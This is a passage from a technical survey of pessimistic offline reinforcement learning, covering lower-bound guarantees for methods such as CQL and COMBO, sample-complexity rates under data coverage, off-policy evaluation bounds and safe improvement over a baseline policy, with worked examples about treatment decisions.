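|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| B | 10% | 90% | −0.90 | −0.80 |
| Average under the new policy | | | −0.81 | −0.71 |

CQL raises its estimate of drug A's value, so the estimate for a single action can be too high. Kumar and colleagues instead prove that, in every recorded state, the average of Q over the new policy's actions is at most the policy's true value from that state. Without this increase, the bound would hold for each action separately, but it would be lower.

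The average deduction is α times the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the behaviour policy. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that this deduction falls to zero when the two policies match. The deduction does not depend on the number of records, so CQL has the same weakness as behaviour regularisation.

The theorem holds only if the behaviour policy gives every action some probability and α is large enough. The necessary α rises as records become scarcer and as the new policy moves closer to the demonstrator's. In a state where the two policies match exactly, the deduction is zero but the sampling error remains, so no α is large enough. Kumar and colleagues extend the result from tables to linear functions and, under a standard approximation, to neural networks.

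In the full algorithm, the policy and the value function change together. The push-down term then applies to a policy derived from the current values, and the actual policy may not match it yet. The bound holds only if the difference is small, so Kumar and colleagues give the policy a lower learning rate than the value function. On all three tasks where they compared predicted values with actual returns, CQL's predictions were below the returns, while the other methods tended to overestimate.

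Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, combine the idea with a learned transition model. COMBO pushes values down on state-action pairs that the policy visits in simulation and up on recorded pairs. For a table, the deduction is

β(ρ(s, a) − d(s, a))/d_f(s, a),

where ρ is the pair's share of the simulated path, d is its share of the data, and d_f is its share of the mixture of real and simulated data used for training. Suppose the mixture is half real and half simulated. A pair that makes up 4% of the simulated path and 1% of the data loses 1.2β, and a pair with these shares reversed gains 1.2β. If the simulated data come from the current policy, a pair that is missing from the data loses 2β, whereas CQL's ratio has no upper limit.

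Yu and colleagues prove that with a large enough β, COMBO's average value estimate over starting states is a lower bound on the policy's true value. COMBO may still overestimate the values of recorded states. Its average value estimate on the data is at least as high as CQL's if the learned policy, as measured by an average probability ratio, is closer to the demonstrator's in simulated states than in recorded ones.

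| Method | Quantity proved to be a lower bound | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Version space | Starting value of every policy | ℱ contains every policy's true value function |
| CQL, push down only | Value of every action in recorded states | Q is a table, α is large enough |
| CQL | Policy's average value in each recorded state | Same, and the policy changes slowly |
| COMBO | Policy's average value over starting states | Q is a table, β is large enough |

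Yu and colleagues choose β without trials in the environment by picking the setting that gives simulated state-action pairs the lowest average value relative to recorded ones. This guards against overestimating the value of simulated pairs, but it does not show that β is large enough for the theorem to apply.

### When knowing the optimal values is not enough

Realizability for every policy is a strong assumption. Methods such as CQL suggest a weaker one, that ℱ need only contain the optimal value function Q*, which gives the value of each action if every later choice is the best possible. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, proved that this is not enough, even when ℱ is also Bellman complete and the data cover the best policy.

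In their construction, an episode has three moves. The first is a choice between actions u and v. One of them, which may be either, gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + Δ, and the other does so with probability ½. The better action leads to a random state in a group W_B and the worse one to a random state in a group W_A. The two groups are equally large, and nothing about a state shows which group it belongs to. The second move is forced and earns nothing. It leads from W_A to a final state s_A and from W_B to a final state s_B, where the learner chooses among three actions:

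| Final state | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_A | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| s_B | 0 | −2 | 1 |

In half the versions of the problem, x and y are swapped. The demonstrator chose u and v equally often and always finished with z, so the data contain no trials of x or y. The best policy takes the better first action and then z, earning 1.5 + Δ on average. The data cover this policy well, with C = 2.

Only four functions are candidates for Q*, one for each combination of the better first action and the safe choice between x and y. All four give every middle state a value of 1, because the best final action earns 1 in both s_A and s_B. Under Q*, the wrong first action therefore reduces the return by only Δ. In practice the reduction is much larger, because the learner arrives in s_A without knowing whether x or y is safe. Guessing earns −0.5 on average, so the learner does better by taking z, which earns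 0. Choosing the first action at random and then taking z falls short of the best policy by ½ + Δ/2.

To do better, the learner has to find out which first action is better. It can compare their rewards, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records. It can also try to trace where each action leads. Because the records are separate transitions, it would then need to see the same middle state once after a first action and once before a final state, which takes on the order of the square root of the number of states. With Δ = 0.01 and a million states, comparing rewards takes about 10,000 records and tracing takes about 1,000. Both numbers can be made arbitrarily large, although there are never more than four candidates. Liu and colleagues extend the construction to show that recording whole episodes does not remove the difficulty.

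This does not contradict Xie and colleagues' guarantee. Under a policy that always ends with z, states in W_A have value 0 and states in W_B have value 1. To satisfy their assumption, a class would therefore need a function for every way of dividing the middle states into two groups. The logarithm of the number of functions grows in proportion to the number of states, and so does the number of records the guarantee requires.

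### Pessimism about values and about policies

Part of the trouble is that methods based on Q* usually apply pessimism to value functions when they should apply it to policies. They pick the candidate function whose best achievable value is lowest and act as if it were true. Liu and colleagues call this value-centric pessimism, while policy-centric pessimism picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. Their example, shown here for Δ = 0.01, has one state and two candidate functions.

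| Action | Value under f₁ | Value under f₂ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| y | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |

The best achievable value is 1 under f₁ and 0.51 under f₂. Value-centric pessimism therefore selects f₂ and takes y, which loses 1 if f₁ is true. Policy-centric pessimism takes x, which loses at most 0.02.

In a problem with many steps, a function in the Q* class does not give the worst-case value of an arbitrary policy, because it assumes the best choices from then on. Liu and colleagues get around this by considering every transition and reward model M whose optimal value function is among the candidates. Let π_M be the best policy under M. Their rule chooses a policy, possibly at random, to minimise the maximum over M of

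J_M(π_M) − J_M(π) − κD(M).

The first two terms are the policy's shortfall under M. D(M) measures the largest disagreement between M and any candidate function, as a squared average Bellman error along the path of π_M. It reduces the weight of models whose best policies the data cover poorly, and the constant κ sets how strongly it does so.

The minimised maximum is the decision complexity, and D for the true model is the estimation error. Since the true model is one of those considered, its expression cannot exceed the maximum, so

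expected shortfall ≤ decision complexity + κ × estimation error.

In the four-function construction, the estimation error shrinks at the usual rate as records accumulate, but the decision complexity remains large. This is because the surviving functions imply different first actions, and the data do not show how to recover from the wrong one.

Liu and colleagues give three alternative conditions for controlling each part. Any condition for the first part works with any condition for the second, and only two of the nine combinations were known before.

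| Limits decision complexity | Limits estimation error |
|---|---|
| A clear gap in value between the best and second-best actions | Bellman completeness |
| A penalty in the objective for departing from a reference policy | A class of functions that contains the ratio of the best policy's occupancy to the data's frequency |
| Continuous actions whose values fall off fast enough away from the best one | Bellman errors with a low-dimensional structure, and two independent records from each sampled policy |

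For a task of H steps with a gap of Δ, the shortfall is of order H/Δ times the square root of the estimation error, so halving the gap requires four times as many records for the same shortfall. Adding a penalty for departing from the reference policy removes the need for a gap, but the guarantee then applies to the penalised value and weakens as the penalty gets smaller. The rule also requires searching over all models that match the candidates, the kind of search that value functions were meant to avoid.

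The same analysis gives the first guarantee for CQL beyond the tabular setting, for a version with a KL penalty in the objective. With a suitable weight on the Bellman error, the learned policy's value falls short of the best policy's by order 1/√n if the data cover the best policy. But the proof shows only that CQL's estimate of the value at the start is at most the *best* policy's value, plus an error that shrinks with more data. The estimate could still exceed the learned policy's true value.

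## How much data the bounds need, and how the methods compare

Theorists compare pessimistic methods by how many records each one needs to produce, with high probability, a policy whose value is within ε of the best policy's. This number depends on how well the data cover the best policy, the number of states S, and the length of the task.

### One good policy instead of all of them

Some guarantees rely on an assumption that Yin and colleagues explain, which is even stronger than all-policy coverage. Every reachable state-action pair must appear in the data with some minimum frequency. With 100 states and 10 actions, that minimum is at most 1 in 1,000. If the rarest drug choice makes up 1 in 100,000 records, the guarantee will be very weak. Under single-policy coverage, the rare choice matters only if the best policy uses it, and C might be 2.

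A problem with a single state shows why C determines the amount of data needed. If the best action makes up at least 1/C of N records, the learner has about N/C records of it, and its lower bound is within about √(C/N) of its true value. By the inequality behind pessimism, the learner loses no more than that, however badly the data cover the other actions. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove this result and show that no algorithm can do substantially better when C is at least 2. They also show that choosing the action with the highest average reward can fail even with good data. For any dataset size from 500 up, they construct a problem in which the best action makes up over 90% of the data on average and this method still loses about 0.3.

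The records are divided among S states, so the number needed grows with SC. The number of actions, A, affects it only through C and a logarithm. If the data cover all state-action pairs equally, C can be as large as SA, because the best policy may spend nearly all its time in one state. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, refine the coefficient by counting any occupancy above 1/S as 1/S. With equal coverage, the refined coefficient is at most A, and the number of records needed falls from order S²A to SA.

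### Reaching the minimum

For sequential problems, Rashidinejad and colleagues use lower-confidence-bound value iteration (VI-LCB), which works much like the pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues. VI-LCB needs on the order of SC/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) records. Rashidinejad and colleagues' lower bound on the number of records any algorithm needs has (1 − γ)³ in place of (1 − γ)⁵, a difference of 10,000 times at a discount factor of 0.99.

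Li and colleagues close this gap with two changes, each of which reduces the data needed by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The original algorithm splits the data across roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds, so that the values from one round are independent of the records in the next. This leaves only a small part of the data for each round. Li and colleagues reuse all the records in every round, and their proof handles the resulting dependence with a leave-one-out argument.

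They also replace the Hoeffding margin, which assumes that the values of the next states vary over their whole range. Their margin comes from Bernstein's inequality and is roughly

√(c · ln(N/((1 − γ)δ)) · Var(V(s′)) / N(s, a)),

where N(s, a) is the number of records for the pair, Var is the estimated variance and c is a constant. This helps because the variance cannot be at its maximum at every step. The variances at separate steps add up to the variance of the total reward, which is itself limited.

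Li and colleagues also prove a matching minimax lower bound, a limit on what any algorithm can guarantee in the worst case. They construct two problems with different best policies that produce very similar data. With too few records, any algorithm misses the target on at least one of them with probability at least 1/8.

The two bounds match in form, but their constants are far apart. With 100 states, C = 2, γ = 0.9 and a target of 0.2 on a scale of 10, the lower bound rules out a guarantee only below about 200 records, while the upper bound, with its stated constants, guarantees success only after nearly 700 trillion. The constant in the margin, c = 144, is also impractical, because in a dataset of a million records a pair would need about 5,700 of them before its margin fell below 10, the highest possible value. The rates are useful for seeing how the data requirement grows with the horizon,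 but not for deciding how many records a hospital should collect.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with H steps in which the transition probabilities may differ at every step. There are then H times as many probabilities to learn, and the minimum is of order H⁴SC/ε². Their method stores no transition model. For each record it updates one entry in a table,

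Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)Q(s, a) + η[r + V(s′) − b],

where b is the margin and η is a step size that depends on how often the pair has appeared. The algorithm reads the dataset only once, but needs H⁶SC/ε² records.

Variance reduction lowers this requirement. The learner splits V into a fixed reference function and a remainder. It estimates the average of the reference from a large batch of records, and a small batch is enough for the remainder because it varies so little. The rate then reaches the minimum, but only once the dataset passes a threshold of order H⁶SC for Q-learning, or H⁹SC for a variance-reduced form of value iteration from a 2021 paper by Xie and coauthors. With 10 steps, 100 states and C = 2, these are 200 million and 200 billion records. Li and colleagues' method has no such threshold and doesn't need variance reduction.

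The table leaves out constants and logarithms. C is the coefficient of the best policy, and d is the number of features in a linear model. The rate for linear models comes from adding up the penalties along the best policy's path.

| Method | Main assumption | Coverage | Records needed | Can it be run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI-LCB, Hoeffding margin | Table, discounted | One policy | SC/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) | Yes |
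| VI-LCB, Bernstein margin | Table, discounted | One policy | SC/((1 − γ)³ε²) | Yes |
| *Minimax lower bound* | Table, discounted | One policy | SC/((1 − γ)³ε²) | |
| Worst case over L1-type sets | Table, discounted | One policy | S²C/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | Yes |
| Worst case over smaller chi-square sets | Table, discounted, large dataset | One policy | SC/((1 − γ)³ε²) | Yes |
| VI-LCB, Hoeffding margin | Table, H steps | One policy | H⁶SC/ε² | Yes |
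| Pessimistic Q-learning | Table, H steps | One policy | H⁶SC/ε² | Yes, in one pass |
| Variance-reduced value iteration | Table, H steps | One policy | H⁴SC/ε² + H⁶·⁵SC/ε | Yes |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning | Table, H steps | One policy | H⁴SC/ε² + H⁵SC/ε | Yes |
| VI-LCB, Bernstein margin | Table, H steps | One policy | H⁴SC/ε² | Yes |
| *Minimax lower bound* | Table, H steps | One policy | H⁴SC/ε² | |
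| Linear pessimistic value iteration | Linear model, H steps | One policy | d³H⁵C/ε² | Yes |
| CPPO (likelihood set) | Class ℳ contains the true model | One policy, C† ≤ C | C† ln\|ℳ\|/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | Not exactly |
| Version space of value functions | Class ℱ is complete and contains every policy's values | One policy | C ln(\|ℱ\|\|Π\|)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | Not exactly |
| PSPI | Same | One policy | Grows as 1/ε⁵, or 1/ε³ if linear | Yes, if linear |

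Methods for general classes avoid the dependence on S, but they need stronger assumptions and usually intractable searches. In 2026, Liu, Snyder and Wei used their four-function construction to prove that single-policy coverage is also not enough when the optimal value function is the only one the class is guaranteed to contain, even if the class is Bellman complete. All of these rates assume that the learned policy will act in the environment that produced the data.

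In a tabular problem with S states and A actions, the number of samples needed can be far smaller than the number of transition probabilities, which is about S²A. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a learner can therefore find a good policy even when its estimated transition model is completely wrong, as long as it has good estimates of average values along the best policy's path.

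### How coverage falls as tasks get longer

Shi and colleagues define C as the largest ratio, at any step, between the best policy's probability of making a decision and the demonstrator's probability of making the same decision. The rates grow only in proportion to C, but C can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the task, H.

Suppose the demonstrator takes the best action 90% of the time and no policy can recover from a mistake. The best policy always makes the right decision at step h, while the demonstrator does so with probability 0.9ʰ, because every earlier decision must also have been right. After H steps, C is therefore 1/0.9ᴴ.

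| Steps | 90% correct, slips irrecoverable | 99% correct, slips irrecoverable | 90% correct, slips corrected by the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 38,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

Only one patient in 38,000 would receive the best treatment at all 100 steps, so a hospital with 10,000 patients would probably have no complete example. If a mistake has no lasting effect, the length of the task makes no difference.

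*The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves a general form of this result. The experimenter may choose the behaviour policy, but only before seeing any data. Even the best choice then requires on the order of A^min(S−1, H)/ε² episodes in the worst case. With 2 actions, 20 steps and at least 21 states, this is about a million/ε². With only 5 states, it is 16/ε², however long the task. The exponential growth remains even when starting from a nearly optimal policy, but a learner that can adjust its data collection along the way avoids it.

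Single-policy guarantees do not contradict this result, because C is exponentially large in the hard cases. Xiao and colleagues don't expect pessimism to have a major advantage in those cases. They also say that most benchmark datasets come from noisy versions of near-optimal policies, which they consider an unrealistic way to collect data. Such data favour pessimistic algorithms.

### From expert demonstrations to mixed records

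Rashidinejad and colleagues use C to describe a range of datasets. At C = 1, the records come from an expert who follows the best policy, and higher values allow more decisions that differ from the expert's. They ask whether one algorithm can do as well as possible at every value of C, since the learner does not know it.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, with a single state, no setting of the margin makes choosing by lower bounds optimal both when C is below 2 and when it is above 2. If C is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the data on average, so the error from choosing the most frequent action shrinks exponentially as the number of records grows. With C = 1.25 and 100 records, the expected loss from this choice is below one in a billion, while the guarantee for lower bounds is only of order 0.1. But if C is above 2, the most frequent action may be a bad one.

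With two or more states and one decision in each, such as a single choice of drug for each patient, lower bounds are optimal for every C, up to logarithms. The loss is of order

√(S(C − 1)/N) + S/N.

With 100 states and 100,000 records, this is 0.001 for pure expert data, 0.011 at C = 1.1 and 0.033 at C = 2. Near C = 1 the loss falls as 1/N instead of 1/√N, which matches the rate for imitation. Choosing the most frequent action in each state fails when C is slightly above 1, because the demonstrator can still be wrong most of the time in a few states. On some problems this rule loses at least C − 1 no matter how many records there are.

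The S/N term comes from states where the best action never appears in the data. With expert data, a state that makes up a share p of cases is missing with probability about e^(−pN). It therefore adds at most p·e^(−pN) to the expected loss, which is never more than 1/(eN). Summed over S states, this is at most S/(eN).

The factor C − 1 arises because lower bounds lead the learner to imitate when one action dominates. In states where the best action is at least ten times as common as all the others together, its margin is so much smaller than theirs that the learner almost always chooses it. Only the remaining states cause substantial losses, and their total share is at most of order C − 1.

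In sequential problems, this argument fails because the comparison between two actions also depends on estimates of later values, whose errors can outweigh the difference in margins. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a loss of order S/((1 − γ)⁴N) when C exceeds 1 by no more than about 1/N. For larger C, their upper bound is √(SC/((1 − γ)⁵N)), while their lower bound contains C − 1 instead of C. The two bounds therefore do not match when C is between roughly 1 + 1/N and 1.1. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that VI-LCB is optimal in this range too, and confirm this for a small three-step example. Li and colleagues' lower bound does not rule out the faster rate, because their refined coefficient can be 1 or less even when the data are far from expert.

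### When reinforcement learning beats copying

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare pessimistic learning with behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation. They assume that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, as in tasks that simply succeed or fail. With H = 1/(1 − γ), and without constants and logarithms, the bounds on the loss are

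copying: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N;

pessimistic learning: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N.

If C is exactly 1, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below order SH/N, and copying achieves that rate. The loss comes from states missing from the data, where recorded rewards don't help without further assumptions.

If the demonstrator makes mistakes, pessimistic learning does better than copying given enough data, because its loss shrinks towards zero as long as C is finite, while copying converges to the demonstrator's performance. For 100 states, H = 100, C = 1.01 and a million records, the bounds on the loss are about 0.51 for copying and 0.11 for pessimistic learning.

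Reinforcement learning can also outperform imitation when only a few states are critical. A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes but must steer precisely through a narrow doorway. Reinforcement learning can use rewards to learn that many actions are good enough in the open room, while imitation tries to reproduce the expert's exact choices. Kumar and colleagues prove an advantage when critical states take up at most 1/H of the time, the data visit states as often as the best policy does, and every state-action pair has enough records. Their proof covers a method that keeps the policy close to the data, and they only conjecture that the result extends to other offline methods.

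Their most surprising claim is that reinforcement learning on noisy data can beat copying the same amount of expert data. They assume that any state-action pair the best policy visits at least b/H of the time makes up at least a fraction b of the data. Setting b to about √H/N gives a loss bound of order √H, compared with H for copying. But their assumption about rewards means the loss can never exceed 1, so a bound of √H guarantees nothing. A larger b, √(H/N), gives a useful bound whose main terms shrink as (H/N)^(1/4). This is better than copying's SH/N only while N is below about S^(4/3)H. The larger b also makes the coverage condition stricter, because at most 1/b pairs can each make up a fraction b of the data.

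The experiments support the claim more strongly. On three simulated grasping tasks, copying expert data succeeded 15%, 17% and 33% of the time. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), trained on an equal amount of noisy data, succeeded 86%, 90% and 92% of the time. Trained on expert data, CQL succeeded 12%, 20% and 23% of the time without tuning, and 24%, 50% and 52% after tuning that used only the dataset. Much of CQL's advantage on expert data therefore depended on tuning.

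### Whether other rules do as well

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, question whether worst-case theory favours pessimism at all. They study problems with one state in which the number of records nᵢ for each action is fixed. A learner picks the action with the highest value of

average reward + α/√nᵢ.

A rule with negative α is pessimistic, one with α = 0 chooses the action with the highest average, and one with positive α is optimistic. All three are provably minimax optimal, up to logarithmic factors, for a wide range of α. In the worst case, the best action may be the one with the fewest records, and no rule can reliably determine whether it is. The worst-case loss is therefore of order 1/√(smallest nᵢ) for every rule.

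This is compatible with the results of Rashidinejad and colleagues, who consider only problems in which the best action makes up at least 1/C of the data on average. That condition excludes the cases in which optimism would have done better.

Xiao and colleagues then look for a finer criterion. They prove that no algorithm can match, on every problem, the best result that any minimax-optimal algorithm achieves there, even up to a constant factor. The criterion that favours pessimism divides the loss by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value, even when that action is known. This ratio is at most a constant times √(ln n) for the pessimistic rule, where n is the total number of records, but it can exceed any constant multiple of √(ln n) for the other two rules.

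The earlier two-action example, with 1,000 records of A and 2 of B, shows how the criterion works. The difficulty is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of records of the best action, so it is 0.03 if A is best and 0.71 if B is. When A is worth 0.70 and B 0.95, the pessimistic learner chooses A and loses 0.25, about a third of the difficulty. If B is instead worth 0.5, an optimistic learner will probably choose it and lose 0.20, over six times the difficulty. More records of A would increase this ratio.

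This criterion does not penalize a learner for missing a good action that rarely appears in the data, so it builds in much the same preference as single-policy coverage. Xiao and colleagues give a separate reason to expect that pessimism will usually help. Suppose m of k actions, chosen at random, have many records and the others have one each. The loss bound for pessimism is then lower than the bound for optimism with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This is 50% for two actions with one well recorded, and 99.6% for ten actions with five well recorded. Optimism has the advantage only when the bad actions are well recorded and none of the good ones are. In simulations, pessimism also had lower actual losses than optimism on a growing share of problems as the number of actions increased.

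## Certifying a policy against the demonstrator's own performance

A hospital that has already learned a treatment policy needs to know whether that policy is good enough to deploy, which is a narrower problem than the one these rates apply to. It needs a lower bound on the policy's value and a standard to compare it with, the obvious one being what its physicians achieve now. Steier points out that evaluating a policy is easier than finding a good one, because the data only have to cover the states the tested policy reaches and the actions it takes there. The bound also needs to hold only for that policy, provided the hospital tests it on records that weren't used to train it.

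### Reweighting recorded episodes

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, compute such a bound without a transition model or a value function. They give more weight to episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce than the demonstrator was. If R is an episode's total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, its weighted return is

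X = R × product over steps of π(a | s)/π_b(a | s).

If the physicians start vasopressin 20% of the time in some state and the new policy would do so 60% of the time, that decision multiplies the episode's weight by 3. The average of X over many episodes approaches the new policy's value if the demonstrator takes each of the policy's actions at least some of the time. Otherwise the average is too low, because the missing returns cannot be negative, and a lower bound therefore stays valid.

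A few episodes can have enormous weights. In one test, a simulated car had to climb a hill in at most 20 steps. Over 100,000 episodes, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the largest possible weighted return, so it is useless here.

Thomas and colleagues instead cap each weighted return at a threshold c, using Y = min(X, c). Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the policy's value. With probability at least 1 − δ,

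J(π) ≥ mean of Y − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of Y, n is the number of episodes and J is on the rescaled 0-to-1 scale. A low threshold throws away real returns, while a high one enlarges the last term. The threshold must not depend on the episodes in the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it with a twentieth of the data and compute the bound with the rest. For the car, the best threshold was around 100, which makes the last term only about 0.009.

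| Method | 95% lower bound (average weighted return: 0.191) |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Variance-based bound without a cap | −129,703 |
| Anderson's bound, which uses the largest observed return | 0.055 |
| Variance-based bound with a cap | 0.154 |

Another test used a simulator built from a large company's website, where a policy chose up to 20 advertisements for each visitor. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. With 2 million episodes, the 95% lower bound was 0.077, just above the existing policy's value, and with 5 million it was 0.0803. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect this much data in a few weeks, which no intensive care unit could do.

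The data requirement also grows exponentially with episode length. If the ratio π/π_b can reach K at each step, the weight can reach K^H after H steps, and in Jiang and Xie's bound the number of episodes needed is proportional to K^H. Their example has one state and two actions. Suppose the demonstrator tosses a coin at each of 20 steps and the new policy always takes the first action. About one episode in a million matches the new policy throughout and has a weight of about a million, and the rest have a weight of zero. Yet a few hundred records of each action would be enough to estimate the policy's value, because the state is the same at every step. Reweighting cannot use this because it treats every history as different. Methods that do use it can have errors that grow only polynomially with the number of steps, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

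Because the method ignores the states, it still works if the future depends on more than the current state. But it requires knowing the probability with which the demonstrator chose each action. Advertising software can log these probabilities, but they are unknown when the demonstrator is a physician.

*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) uses approximate bounds based on resampling the data, on the grounds that the exact bounds need too much data for fields such as robotics. *PERRY* (2025) adds synthetic data to real records to estimate confidence intervals. The original bound is still in use. In *Hi-CoLA* (2026), a controller for flexible-route buses relies on a neural network trained to approximate it.

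### From a bound to a decision

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns the bound into a deployment rule. The user sets a minimum performance and an error probability δ, and the algorithm returns a new policy only if the lower bound on its performance exceeds the minimum. The chance of returning a policy that performs below the minimum is at most δ.

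The guarantee weakens with repeated use. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" (ICML 2015) originally stated that the chance of an error over k rounds of improvement was at most 2δ, but its errata (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. With δ at 5%, the chance of an error over ten rounds could therefore be up to 50%.

Using the same records to choose among many candidate policies and to certify the chosen one also weakens the guarantee. *SNPL* (2025) adds random noise when it narrows down the candidates, so that the selection depends less on the particular records, and then corrects the bounds for the candidates that remain. If no candidate passes, it returns the existing policy.

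### Letting an adversary steer a learned model

Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinated Adversarial Control for Conservative Offline Policy Evaluation*, avoid weights altogether. Their method, HAMBO, does not need the demonstrator's action probabilities, and its bound remains valid where the policy leaves the data. It assumes that the next state is an unknown function f(s, a) plus random noise. A statistical model fitted to the records gives a prediction μ(s, a) and an uncertainty σ(s, a) for each component of the state. An adversary then shifts the prediction:

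next state = μ(s, a) + β η(s, a) σ(s, a) + noise,

where it can set each component of η anywhere between −1 and 1. If the model predicts a blood pressure of 70 and βσ is 5, the adversary can choose any prediction from 65 to 75. The bound is the policy's value under the most damaging choice of η. To find it, HAMBO solves another reinforcement learning problem, in which the shifts are the actions and the reward is the negative of the policy's.

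The proof needs a calibrated model, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, f lies within βσ of μ in every component, for all states and actions at once. Some choice of η then reproduces the real environment, so the bound is valid. Rothfuss and colleagues prove that Gaussian processes, which give a prediction and an error margin at every point, can meet this condition if f is smooth enough and the noise is normally distributed. If the reward and the policy are also smooth and the data cover every region the policy visits, the bound converges to the true value as more data are collected.

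The lower bound may be very low before then. The proof shows that the gap is at most the model's average uncertainty along the policy's path, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. If small changes in one state carry over in full to the next state, this factor at least doubles with every step, so over 100 steps it exceeds 10²⁹.

The measured bounds were much better than that. Rothfuss and colleagues tested HAMBO with neural networks on three simulated tasks (a pendulum, a hopping robot and a running cheetah), rescaling each policy's true return to 1. HAMBO's bounds stayed below 1 in all five runs of every setting, while the same networks without an adversary often overestimated the return, especially for the hopping robot. The bounds moved towards 1 as the data grew from 10,000 records to a million or more, and fell as episodes got longer. On the pendulum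 task with 400 steps, two of the three versions gave bounds too low to fit on the published graph. Nobody has proved that these networks are calibrated, and five runs are too few to establish a 95% success rate.

Two of the versions use an ensemble of networks. The first lets the adversary switch networks at every step, as in a rectangular uncertainty set. The second makes it keep one network for the whole episode, so its bound is never lower than the first's. Its bounds still held in every test, which suggests that the extra conservatism of the rectangular set was unnecessary on these tasks.

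### Return, improvement and regret

A lower bound on a policy's return does not determine whether the policy beats the demonstrator, because the same uncertainty affects both of their returns. In the following example, two transition models fit the data. For each model, improvement is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's, and regret is the best available policy's return minus the policy's.

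| Policy | Return, model 1 | Return, model 2 | Worst return | Worst improvement | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| A | 3 | 2 | **2** | −2 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **+0.5** | 3 |
| C | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | **1.1** |

Maximising the worst return selects A, although A earns 2 less than the demonstrator if model 1 is true. Maximising the worst improvement selects B, which beats the demonstrator under both models. Minimising the worst regret selects C, because every other policy has a regret of at least 3 under model 1, but C could earn 0.1 less than the demonstrator. Without C, minimising the worst regret would also select B.

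When the environment is known, maximising return and minimising regret are equivalent, because the best policy's value is a constant. Jiang and Xie note that the two differ under pessimism, where the best policy's value changes from model to model. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the set of models contains the true model with probability 1 − α, a policy's worst regret over the set is an upper bound on its true regret with at least that probability. This certificate limits how far the policy can fall short of the best policy, but the policy could still perform worse than the demonstrator.

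The return and improvement criteria conflict only when the demonstrator's value is uncertain. A hospital with many complete episodes could tell whether its physicians average a return of 5 or 1, and discard one of the models. The criteria are more likely to disagree when there are few episodes, the models differ only in rare events, or the reference policy did not produce the data.

### Improving on a baseline under every plausible model

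The simplest safety test bounds each policy's return separately and accepts a new policy only if its lowest possible return exceeds the baseline's highest. It would reject B, whose lowest return is 1.5, because the demonstrator might earn 5. It would even reject the demonstrator's own policy, whose lowest possible return can't exceed its highest. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example in which the best policy earns 11 or −9 and the baseline earns 10 or −10, depending on the model. The best policy earns 1 more than the baseline under either model, but the test rejects it because −9 is less than 10.

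They propose maximising the worst improvement directly:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of [J(π, P) − J(π_b, P)].

The same P now applies to both policies, so uncertainty that affects them equally cancels out. Choosing the baseline scores zero, so the best score is never negative. If 𝒫 contains the true model, the resulting policy therefore does at least as well as the baseline, and its shortfall from the best policy never exceeds the baseline's. Petrik and colleagues also bound this shortfall. For rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and an average L1 error limit of 0.02 along both the best policy's path and the baseline's, it is at most 7.2, where returns range from −10 to 10.

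The policy may have to randomise to guarantee an improvement over the baseline. In one example with two possible models, the first of two actions improves on the baseline by 1 under the first model and by 0 under the second, and the second action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees any improvement, but choosing between them by a fair coin toss guarantees an average improvement of ½ under either model.

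The cancellation makes finding the worst model for a fixed policy NP-hard, even with an sa-rectangular set, because the adversary must lower one policy's return without lowering the other's. If the transitions under the baseline's actions are known exactly, the baseline's value is a constant and the problem becomes an ordinary robust Markov decision process. Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm makes this assumption. In tests on a customer-interaction grid and on trading energy with a battery, it usually improved on the baseline more than the standard robust method did, particularly with little data. But the safety proof no longer holds if the baseline's transitions are in fact uncertain. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) also point out, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, that the assumption removes all pessimism if the baseline gives every action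 some probability.

### Copying the demonstrator where records are few

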